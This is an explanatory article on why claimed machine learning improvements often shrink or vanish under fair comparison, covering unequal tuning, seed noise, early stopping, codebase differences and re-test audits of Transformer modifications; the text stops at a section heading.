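# How often claimed machine learning improvements fail under fair comparison or at larger scale

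## What counts as a failed improvement?

Machine learning researchers regularly publish changes to how people build and train models, and they usually report that each change makes a model better or more efficient. When other researchers re-test some of these changes against a stronger version of the existing method, in different code, or on larger models, the reported gain often shrinks and sometimes disappears. How often changes fail depends heavily on what counts as a failure, because a change can fall short in several different ways.

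### Training a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The weights start out random. At each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pretraining repeats this process over a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) attributes most of the intelligence of modern AI systems to pretraining. Developers usually add further stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score.

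An architecture change alters the calculation that turns text into predictions. Nearly all language models use a design called the Transformer, and a typical proposal replaces one part of it, such as the activation function, a simple curve that the network applies to its intermediate numbers. An optimizer is the rule that updates the weights at each step. The standard one is AdamW, for which Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give this formula:

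new w = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is a weight and m is a running average of its recent gradients (a gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, the error changes as the weight increases). The running average of the squared gradients is v, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and the weight decay λ pulls weights toward zero. "Training method" is a looser term for the rest of the recipe, including which data the model is trained on, how the learning rate changes over the run, and what happens after pretraining.

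### How researchers measure a gain

Every claimed improvement is a comparison with an existing method, called the baseline. Both methods have hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and regularization strength that training does not adjust, so someone must choose them beforehand. Researchers find good values by training the model repeatedly with different settings and keeping the best result. The number of settings they try for a method is its tuning budget.

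Two runs of the same method also differ slightly, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. The noise floor is the spread in an unchanged method's results across seeds or repeated evaluations. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) measured it for a Transformer with 223 million weights. Five runs of the baseline gave an average loss of 2.182 early in training, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An activation function called GeLU reached 2.179, a difference that could easily be luck. Another, SwiGLU, reached 2.127, about eleven standard deviations better than the baseline.

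The loss in these figures is the validation loss, which measures the model's prediction error on text held out of training. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. The baseline finished training at 1.838, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 6.3 equally likely tokens. Losses are comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and split it into tokens the same way.

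Downstream evaluation means testing the trained model on tasks such as question answering. Pretraining loss and downstream scores mostly agree, but imperfectly. Across the variants that Fedus and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between loss and task score was 0.87 on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, but only 0.69 on WebQuestions, which tests factual recall. Later training stages weaken the link further because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of the progress in between to later training stages and reasoning.

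Loss and task scores come in different units, so researchers often convert gains into compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

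1. Train a model in the ordinary way with compute C and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C plus the new technique, and record that performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the ordinary method would need to match the result of step 2.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the ordinary method would have needed five times the compute to match the new method's performance, the gain is 5×. That figure applies only to one measure of performance and one amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, an early method for training models on human feedback, above 3,900× for following instructions, but report no gain on many other language benchmarks. Because the gain can also vary with compute, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C)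 matches the performance of the old method with compute C, so "a 2× gain" is incomplete without a value for C.

### Five outcomes that people call failure

A claimed improvement can fail because nobody can reproduce the result. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses "reproducible" only for the narrowest check, which repeats an experiment with the same data and tools. If the re-run misses the reported figure by more than the noise floor, the original result may have come from a lucky seed, a bug or an unreported step. Whatever the cause, the published number is then weak evidence for the gain.

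A gain can also disappear when the baseline is tuned. The reported numbers may all be correct, but the new method beat only a poorly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW recipe that several optimizer papers had used on a model of about 100 million weights, and made it up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. A new optimizer with a reported 2× speedup over the old recipe might therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

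Other gains are real in the setting where they were first found, even against a strong baseline, but do not carry over to other code or tasks. A gain transfers if it still appears in another codebase, task or model size. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* calls a result "robust" if it holds on the same data under a different analysis, for example in reimplemented code, and "generalisable" if it holds when both data and tools change. Fedus and colleagues think poor transfer is a plausible reason why most of the Transformer modifications they re-tested brought no meaningful improvement. Their evidence is indirect, because they mainly ruled out other explanations, such as faulty reimplementation.

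Researchers test ideas on small models largely in order to use them on big ones, but a gain may shrink or reverse as models grow. The fastest optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If such a trend continued, the factor could drop below 1×, and the new optimizer would then need more compute than the old one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses changes that help little or even hurt at small scale and help more as compute grows. It gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the gain from mixture of experts, an existing design that uses only part of the network for each token, rises from 1.1× to 4×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments in which the Transformer's measured advantage over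 an older design, the LSTM, rose from 6.3× to 26× as compute increased thirtyfold. A researcher who tests only on small models may therefore discard a change that would be valuable at larger scale.

The remaining failures are gains that are real but too small to matter. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured gave less than 2×, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed from one another. Whether a gain is too small depends on the price of the training run and the overhead of the change itself. In the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, a mixture of softmaxes lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821 but made the model almost 40% slower. Small gains also take more seeds to confirm. With a fixed number of seeds, a test's power (the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size) falls as the improvement gets closer to the noise floor.

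### One method, several verdicts

An invented example shows how far these definitions can diverge. Suppose a team reports that its new optimizer, Tern, reaches AdamW's final loss with half the tokens on a model of 100 million weights, a 2× gain. Other researchers run four re-tests.

| Re-test | Gain | Any gain? | At least 1.1×? | The claimed 2×? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own code and data, new seeds | 2.0× | Yes | Yes | Yes |
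| The same, with AdamW tuned as thoroughly as Tern | 1.25× | Yes | Yes | No |
| A second codebase, AdamW tuned | 1.2× | Yes | Yes | No |
| The second codebase, AdamW tuned, 1 billion weights | 1.06× | Yes | No | No |

Whether Tern counts as a failed improvement depends on the criterion. Its result reproduces, but the published figure does not match its advantage over a well-tuned AdamW. Someone training models of 100 million weights would benefit from adopting it, while a laboratory preparing a much larger run probably would not bother.

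Whether an improvement fails can also depend on whether it is measured in tokens or hours. The table measures gains in tokens. If each Tern step takes 8% longer than an AdamW step, the last gain falls from 1.06× to 1.06/1.08, or about 0.98×, which makes Tern slightly slower than AdamW in hours. The same problem arises in real comparisons. Wen and colleagues also count mainly tokens, arguing that careful programming can keep the extra time per step under 10% for the optimizers that need it. An overhead close to 10% would cancel most of a 1.1× gain.

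### Base rates, and the difference between useless and harmful

A base rate is the share of a defined group of candidate changes that turn out to be real improvements, or the share that fail. Base rates usually come from audits, which are studies that re-test many published methods, or re-examine many published comparisons, under one protocol. "Most improvements fail" is not yet a base rate because it doesn't specify which candidates are included or what they had to achieve.

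The failure rate can depend heavily on which group of ideas is tested. Fedus and colleagues re-tested published modifications, few of which had come into wide use. Gundlach and colleagues measured components that were already popular and had therefore been through years of informal selection. Neither group closely resembles the full set of ideas that a research team tries in a month, most of which are never published.

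The threshold matters just as much. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured fail if the threshold is 2×, but most pass if any measurable gain counts. The choice of metric can also change the verdict. GeLU finished training with the same loss as the baseline, 1.838, but scored 75.79 on SuperGLUE against the baseline's 71.66. Fedus and colleagues give no spread across seeds for the SuperGLUE scores, so part of that difference may be noise. A gain also depends on what the recipe already contains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had studied, the total gain was 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

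A simple count of failures also combines changes that have no effect with changes that make a model worse. In the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, one alternative way of sharing the model's word tables ended at a loss of 1.840 and a SuperGLUE score of 71.70, practically the same as the baseline. Making all the layers share one set of weights raised the loss to 2.164 and lowered the score on every task. Both changes count as "no improvement", but adopting the first would only have added some work and complexity, while adopting the second would have made the model worse (though also much smaller, which some users might want).

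Researchers can confuse the two errors when they test on too few measures. Transparent attention, which adds connections through the depth of the network, had an early loss of 2.181, indistinguishable from the baseline's 2.182, and a slightly better translation score. But its SuperGLUE score was 54.31, more than 17 points below the baseline. A researcher who had checked only the early loss and translation score would have judged the change harmless.

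These distinctions matter more for an AI system that rewrites its own training or code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems. A system that rewrites itself needs an acceptance rule, a test that a candidate (the proposed new version) must pass before it replaces the incumbent (the version now in use). False acceptance means adopting a candidate that is equal to or worse than the incumbent. The system then builds its later changes on top of that mistake.

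## How can an unfair comparison produce a gain that is not there?

One of two equally good training methods can look clearly better if it gets more tuning, luckier seeds, better code, or a stopping point or measure that favors it. Simple statistics give the expected size of the false gain from tuning and seeds.

### More tuning for the new method

Researchers who tune their own method often run the baseline only once, or copy its result from an earlier paper. Suppose the settings make no real difference, so that every result for either method comes from the same normal distribution with standard deviation s. The expected lead of the best of n tries over a single try is then

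s · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The chance of winning is simpler to find. Among n + 1 equally good results, each is equally likely to be the best, so the method with n tries wins with probability n/(n + 1).

| Tries for the new method | Expected lead over one baseline run | Chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
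| 4 | 1.03s | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 91% |
| 25 | 1.97s | 96% |

If the standard deviation s of validation loss between runs is 0.0021, keeping the best of 25 tries produces an expected false gain of about 0.004. Repeated evaluation can produce a false gain in the same way, even for an untrained model, if someone scores it many times and keeps the best score.

Retraining the chosen settings with a fresh seed removes this kind of luck. But settings usually do affect results, and a better learning rate keeps its advantage however many seeds are used. Wen and colleagues, for example, got their twofold speedup by changing only AdamW's learning rate. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings each for AdamW and for Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix. They then calculated how AdamW would have done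 with fewer settings tried. With one randomly chosen setting, its average loss over training was 7.52% worse than with the best of the 23, and with the best of five it was only 0.42% worse. When both optimizers were tuned, Muon's lead on the two language models tested was 3.25% and 4.46%. Leaving AdamW untuned could therefore have more than doubled the apparent gain.

Some published comparisons mix tuned and untuned methods. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of RelGNN and RelGT, two models for making predictions from databases, tuned their own models but compared them with published baseline results that involved no tuning. RelGNN's released settings span a grid of over 25,000 combinations, and its developers do not explain how they chose among them. RelGNN may still be the better model, but the comparison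 cannot separate the effect of its design from the effect of its tuning.

A gain that comes from tuning can also be credited to a mechanism that was effectively unused. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results of AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how quickly optimizers reach a target on nine tasks. An optimizer called AdEMAMix came second of 13. Its submitters had set its distinctive component, a slow-moving average of past gradients, to phase in over 500,000 steps, but no task ran for much more than 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth.

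Even when every optimizer gets the same number of tries, the winner can depend on that number. Kasimbeg and colleagues also drew random subsets from 100 settings per optimizer. With five tries or fewer, DiLoCo, which wraps AdamW in a second update loop and rarely fails badly, had the best expected score. With more tries, Muon and a variant of AdamW did better.

### Lucky seeds

Even with equal tuning, one method may simply have had the better runs. The mean of n runs has variance s²/n. When two methods have n independent runs each, their variances add, so the difference between their means has

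standard error = s · √(2/n)

A difference is significant at the 5% level (two-sided) if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gain δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting δ = 2.80 · s · √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 · (s/δ)²

With s = 0.0021, detecting a gain of 0.005 takes about 3 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 0.002 takes about 17. These figures assume that s is already known. If researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, they need a t-test, and the numbers rise to about 4 and 19.

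The noise floor varies widely between experiments. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, found a standard deviation of 0.0009 across three seeds for one of their methods at 360 million weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model with 300 million weights trained on only 200 million tokens. Because the formula squares s, the number of seeds needed varies far more than the noise does.

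| Noise measurement | s | Seeds per method for a gain of 0.005 | For a gain of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.0009 | 1 | 3 |
| The example above | 0.0021 | 3 | 17 |
| Fedus and colleagues, early in training | 0.005 | 16 | 98 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 0.0082 | 42 | 264 |

The two methods may also differ in how noisy they are. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.012 over five seeds for an ordinary Transformer, and 0.001 for a much worse variant with some of its internal connections removed. Estimating noise from the baseline alone can then be misleading. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n), where s₁ and s₂ are the methods' standard deviations and n is the number of seeds for each.

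Researchers often train both methods with the same seeds and analyze the difference within each pair so that they need fewer runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that if the two methods are equally noisy and their results have correlation ρ across seeds, the standard error becomes s · √(2(1 − ρ)/n). In Sharma's economic simulator, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, so pairing removed most of the noise.

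Pairing runs by seed may help less with language models. In one comparison by Hu and colleagues, the seed that gave the first method its highest loss gave the second method its lowest. The 95% interval for the difference was about ±0.0057 with pairing and about ±0.0027 without it, calculated from the same six losses. Three seeds are too few to establish a negative correlation, but this result shows that researchers should measure the benefit of pairing before they rely on it.

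Many comparisons use only one run per method. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate that a one-seed check in a contest for faster training would accept about one in seven useless changes as improvements. Noise can also hide gains. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) later repeated its headline run with four more seeds, and the original was the worst of the five.

### Earlier studies of benchmark variance

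Much of the systematic work on this noise predates today's language models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several early studies, including a 2017 study of reinforcement learning and a 2020 study that fine-tuned language models 2,100 times to isolate the effect of the random seed. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that a single fixed test set hides how much the result depends on the choice of test examples, which discourages proper significance testing.

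Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough of these studies, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. On five small tasks in image recognition, language and biology, they varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. The choice of data caused the most variation. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights.

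Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated common ways of declaring a winner. The typical published improvement on their benchmarks was about two standard deviations, almost exactly the lead that a method with no real advantage would get from keeping the best of 25 tries. Comparing single runs and requiring a lead of that size accepted about 10% of changes with no real advantage and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. They recommend estimating how often the new method beats the old one across random variations, and accepting the new method only if that share is reliably above 50% and plausibly at least 75%. In their simulations, this rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and a false negative rate of about 30%.

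Their work also exposes a limit of the seed-count formula. Researchers normally tune a method once and then run the chosen settings with several seeds. All those runs share whatever luck the tuning had, so their results are correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the mean is

s²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · s²

for k runs. The second part approaches ρs² as k grows, so extra seeds eventually stop helping. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, even 100 runs were worth no more than about two fully independent ones.

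Those experiments used small datasets, and the balance is probably different for a model that trains on billions of tokens, but some of the pattern persists. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error from its limited number of test questions. An error bar based on the test questions alone would therefore be much too narrow.

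### A stricter test for small gains

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a procedure for laboratories that can afford only a few runs:

1. For each seed, train the baseline and the new method with the same data and schedule, and record the difference in test accuracy.
2. Resample these differences with replacement many times, average each sample, and use the averages to form a 95% interval, corrected for bias and skew. This is a paired bootstrap.
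3. Randomly flip the signs of the differences many times. The p-value is the share of flips that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one.
4. Claim an improvement only if the whole interval lies above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

Du tried the procedure with three seeds on two image tasks and one text task. The "small" change was label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident. The "medium" change added another modification, such as stronger distortion of the training images.

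| Task and change | Gain in one run (points) | Mean paired gain (95% interval) | Sign-flip p | Unpaired t-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 2.29 | 1.82 (0.37 to 2.62) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 0.32 | 0.93 (0.32 to 1.47) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, small | 1.88 | 1.02 (−1.26 to 2.25) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, medium | 0.66 | 0.93 (0.35 to 1.41) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
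| AG News, small | 0.46 | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.79) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, medium | 0.76 | 1.03 (0.76 to 1.20) | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The procedure accepted none of the six changes. With three seeds it could not have accepted any, though Du presents the result as desirable caution. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, and at least two of them (the observed one and the one with every sign flipped) are as extreme as the observed result. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/8 = 0.25, apart from small random sampling errors. The minimum is still too high with five seeds (0.0625) and first becomes low enough with six (0.031).

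The bootstrap interval has the opposite weakness. An average of resampled differences can't be lower than the smallest difference, so the interval lies above zero whenever all three differences are positive. Even when a change has no effect, all three will be positive by chance one time in eight.

Du's check for false positives doesn't help choose between the tests either. It compared identical code with identical seeds, so every difference was zero by construction. Nobody knows which of the six gains are real, so we can't tell from the table whether the two AG News changes that passed the t-test were false positives. The paired design is sound, but this rule needs at least six seeds. With fewer, it is better to measure the noise floor separately and use the seed-count formula.

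### Stopping before training ends

Some methods improve quickly at first and then fall behind, so a study that ends too early can report a large gain that disappears with more training. One example is POET, a training method that rotates a fixed random weight matrix instead of adjusting its entries freely. Hu and colleagues tested it on a model with 130 million weights. POET's loss was 0.370 lower than tuned AdamW's after 0.59 billion tokens and 0.061 lower after 2 billion, but 0.008 higher after 6 billion and 0.019 higher after 30 billion.

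The learning-rate schedule can also distort comparisons made before training ends. Most schedules lower the learning rate toward the end, and much of the final drop in loss comes during that phase. Halfway through a run, a method with a high learning rate can look worse than it will at the end.

The gap in loss between two methods can shrink while the better method's advantage barely changes, because all losses fall more slowly late in training. Hu and colleagues tested one harmful constraint on the weights in runs of increasing length. The loss it added fell from 0.0052 to 0.0024, but the extra training needed to make up for it fell only from 6.0% to 5.0%.

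### Measures that miss the goal

Akhtar and colleagues compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, on two small language models. Muon was ahead when both processed the same amount of text, but it processed text less than half as fast as AdamW. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead by 6.96% on one model and 3.38% on the other. These figures come from a single GPU and a basic implementation of Muon, so faster code or larger models could reverse the result again.

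A lower loss may also fail to produce better task scores, as happened with sigmoid attention, a modification of the Transformer. When there are many tasks, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. Hayler and colleagues found that papers on the same database benchmark averaged their errors in several incompatible ways, and some left out three to six of the 21 tasks.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results is another way of taking the best of n tries. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing on one measure, it has a 40% chance of passing on at least one of ten independent measures. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%.

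### Details of one codebase

Two implementations of the same method can give different results, so a handicap in the baseline's code can look like a gain for the new method. The public code for POET and for Pion, a related optimizer, stored the weights and running averages of the baseline, AdamW, in the 16-bit format bfloat16. This format keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When Hu and colleagues switched to 32-bit storage in a short POET experiment, AdamW's loss fell by 0.149 and POET's by 0.127, which shrank POET's lead from 0.031 to 0.009. They ran each configuration only once, so the remaining lead could be luck, but the effect on AdamW is far larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

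Pion's developers reported a lead of 0.035 over 16-bit AdamW. In a different setup with longer passages of text, Hu and colleagues found Pion 0.015 behind 16-bit AdamW and 0.095 behind 32-bit AdamW.

In the AlgoPerf results, two versions of Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one element at a time to find out why. Moving to a different software framework added 0.012, and sharing the work between GPUs added 0.017. Using the second version's hyperparameters added 0.109, so much of the gap came from tuning rather than code.

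Sometimes the baseline is broken. Hayler and colleagues traced one baseline's 50% score, no better than guessing, to a bug that fed it only missing values at test time. They also found that some methods could use information from after the official cutoff date. On one database, these methods had years of extra data, which raised their classification scores by more than ten points.

### Can researchers afford fair comparisons?

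The usual objection is that tuning every method equally and repeating every run takes too much compute. *SPICE* (2026), a study of how to train one model across many machines, openly chooses to run each configuration once and use the saved compute for tuning. That is reasonable for large differences. Related experiments that it cites had standard deviations of up to 0.011. At that noise level, two single runs must differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be significant, and a smaller gain would need more runs.

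The reply is weaker when applied to equal tuning, which needs no extra compute. A team with 26 runs can give 13 to each method instead of 25 to its own and one to the baseline, which removes the expected head start of 2s. Thorough tuning does need more compute, but shorter trials can reduce the amount. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gave every optimizer 50 to 100 trials at 20% of the full training length, then retrained the winner at full length with three seeds. The whole study took about 1,400 GPU-hours. With 25 such short trials, a method needs the equivalent of eight full runs, five for tuning and three for the final result. Repeating the tuning at full length for each of three seeds would take 75. Short trials favor settings that work well early, so they carry some of the risk of stopping too soon.

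| Control | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Split the tuning budget evenly | None |
| Record training time as well as tokens | Almost none |
| Match numerical precision and check the baseline's inputs | Some programming time, little compute |
| Measure the noise floor on a small model | About five small runs |
| Retrain the chosen settings with a fresh seed | One full run per method |
| Use several seeds at the largest size | One large run per seed and method |
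| Repeat the tuning for every seed | The whole tuning budget, once per seed |

Researchers already use some of the controls that take less compute. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on a tool for cleaning web text, trained its smallest model with five random seeds on its own data and five on a competitor's. The worst run on its own data beat the best run on the competitor's, which settled which data was better at that size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that takes even less compute: measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a single run.

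Both shortcuts assume that a measurement that takes less compute resembles the noise in a large run, and there is little public data to check this. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) identifies only one public collection of language models with repeated pretraining runs and several checkpoints from each, and its largest models have 410 million weights.

Repeated tuning still takes a lot of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 measurements when they retuned for each one, compared with 21 hours when they tuned once and varied everything else. Confirming small gains in large models also takes a lot of compute. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.0021, confirming a gain of 0.002 takes about 34 full training runs across the two methods, unless pairing the runs reduces the noise.

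## How many Transformer modifications survive re-testing?

Two teams have each re-tested a large set of Transformer changes under a single protocol, and both concluded that most of the changes do not transfer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) re-tested more than 40 changes on a model with 223 million weights. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-tested 19 changes, most of them newer, on models with 1.2 and 3 billion weights. The failure rate depends on the threshold for success and on how faithfully each team rebuilt the changes. Some very large models now use versions of two changes that did badly in the 2026 tests.

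### The 2021 audit

Narang and colleagues rebuilt every change in one codebase, Mesh TensorFlow. Their baseline had 12 layers to process the input and 12 to generate the output. They pretrained each variant to reconstruct missing passages in about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on SuperGLUE, WebQuestions and the summarization test XSum. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. The baseline was competitive, scoring 26.62 on translation, slightly above the 26.4 that the Transformer's inventors had reported for a model of similar size.

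Nearly every variant used the baseline's hyperparameters. Only the variants built on Rezero and Fixup, two methods for stabilizing the start of training, used a different optimizer. To measure noise, the team ran each variant five times for the first eighth of pretraining, but reported only one final loss per variant.

Bugs could have made useful techniques look ineffective, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new implementations. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. Bugs are therefore unlikely for those six techniques, but unsuitable settings could still have hurt their results.

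The main results table lists 51 variants, because many changes appear in several versions. Fifteen finished with a lower loss than the baseline, 35 finished with a higher loss and one tied. If final losses vary between runs as much as the baseline's early losses did (a standard deviation of 0.005), two single runs must differ by about 0.014 for the difference to be significant. By that standard, 10 variants were better than the baseline, 28 were worse and 13 were indistinguishable from it.

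| Criterion | Variants that pass | Share of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower final loss | 15 | 29% |
| Loss lower by more than 0.014 | 10 | 20% |
| Better loss and better scores on all four tasks | 6 | 12% |
| The same, without extra weights | 4 | 8% |

The six variants that won on every measure are based on only three ideas. SwiGLU, GeGLU and ReGLU are gated activation functions, which multiply one set of intermediate numbers by another. RMSNorm is a simpler way to rescale the numbers that pass between layers. The other two are a mixture of experts and a version of it, the Switch Transformer. All three ideas have since become common. The ordinary Transformer that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline already contains SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts.

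The failures are more varied. Some gave up quality for efficiency, such as the model whose layers all share one set of weights. The Funnel Transformer also lost quality, but it needed only about a sixth of the baseline's operations.

Narang and colleagues sort the changes that helped into three groups: simple changes, changes first developed in Mesh TensorFlow, and changes that add weights or computation. Their main evidence that gains depend on implementation details is the success of changes from Mesh TensorFlow, their own codebase. But these groups overlap. Noam Shazeer, who proposed GeGLU and SwiGLU, co-wrote both the audit and the paper that introduced Mesh TensorFlow, so some of the simple changes may also have benefited from being tested in their author's own codebase.

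The team also repeated most of the experiments with a different method of encoding each word's position in the text. This round left out translation. Only three of the six winners (GeGLU, SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer) beat the new baseline on all the remaining measures. RMSNorm still had a lower loss than the baseline but scored worse on all three tasks.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. WebQuestions scores in the table differ by multiples of about 0.26 points, which implies a test of about 378 questions. GeGLU's lead over the new baseline on that test, 24.87 to 24.60, amounts to one question.

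### The 2026 audit

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent chose changes that had at least one published test on a model with 500 million weights or more. They trained each 1.2-billion-weight model on 23 billion tokens with the same AdamW settings, then averaged its accuracy over 12 tasks. The baseline averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.208 points across three seeds. They counted a change as nominally better or worse if its model's average accuracy differed from the baseline's by more than two standard deviations, or about 0.42 points.

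| Result at 1.2 billion weights | Changes |
|---|---|
| Nominally better (6) | Softpick, HybridNorm, QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm, ReLU², Selective Attention |
| Within noise (7) | QK-Norm with GeGLU, Gated Attention with QK-Norm, Softmax-Cap, Selective Attention with QK-Norm, Value-Residual, GeGLU, DenseFormer |
| Nominally worse (6) | Differential attention, LayerScale, hyper-connections, attention residuals, SSMax, sigmoid attention |

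The paper gives the total as 20 modifications, with eight within noise, but both numbers include the baseline itself.

GeGLU won on every measure in the 2021 audit but gained only 0.04 points in the 2026 audit, probably because the 2026 baseline already contained SwiGLU, which does nearly the same job. (The 2026 paper describes its set of modifications as entirely new, but GeGLU was in both audits.) A modification that succeeded in one audit can therefore fail in a later one because the baseline now includes a similar one.

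### Do the statistics hold up?

With 19 tests, some changes will probably pass by luck, so Zhao and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remain statistically significant after the correction.

Their p-values treat 0.208 as the exact noise level, but three runs cannot establish it that precisely. A 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.11 to 1.3 points. A t-test allows for this uncertainty. For one new run with score x, compared with three baseline runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the statistic is

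t = (x − m) / (s · √(1 + 1/3))

with two degrees of freedom. The results look much weaker:

| Change (first run) | Difference (points) | Published p, corrected | t-test p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | 0.00015 | 0.061 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| LayerScale | −0.9 | 0.00018 | 0.062 |
| Hyper-connections | −2.0 | below 0.0000001 | 0.014 |
| Attention residuals | −6.1 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0015 |
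| SSMax | −6.2 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0015 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0002 |

With a correction for 19 tests, an uncorrected p-value must be below 0.0026 to count as significant. Only the three largest losses meet that threshold, and neither improvement is significant even at the usual 0.05 level.

The threshold of two standard deviations is also less strict than it seems, because there were so few baseline runs. A change that does nothing has about a 23% chance of crossing it in either direction, so among 19 useless changes, about two would appear to be improvements. Softmax-Cap, which limits extreme values inside the model, should have had almost no effect because the limit almost never applied in these experiments, yet it scored 0.25 points above the baseline.

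Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick with three seeds, so the evidence for it is stronger than its first run alone. A t-test on all three runs gives p = 0.0053, which rises to 0.10 after correction for 19 tests. They argue that this test needs no correction because it concerns only one method. But they describe Softpick as the strongest change of its type, so they chose it for extra runs partly because of its first score.

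A fairer test leaves out that first run. Softpick's other two runs scored 49.05 and 49.31, an average lead of 0.89 points, close to the first run's 0.93. Comparing those two with the three baseline runs gives p ≈ 0.016. This test needs no correction because the new runs played no part in the choice. Softpick's gain is probably real, but the evidence for HybridNorm is much weaker because it had only one run at this size.

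The seven changes "within noise" may still be useful. Even if 0.208 is exactly right, a change with a true gain of 0.3 points would cross the threshold in only about three out of ten audits. Detecting that gain reliably would take about eight runs per method, according to the seed-count formula.

The noise estimate may also be too low. The paper states in one place that each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, but in another that the data order stayed fixed. If it was fixed, the estimate omits variation from data order.

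### The Softpick that won was a different function

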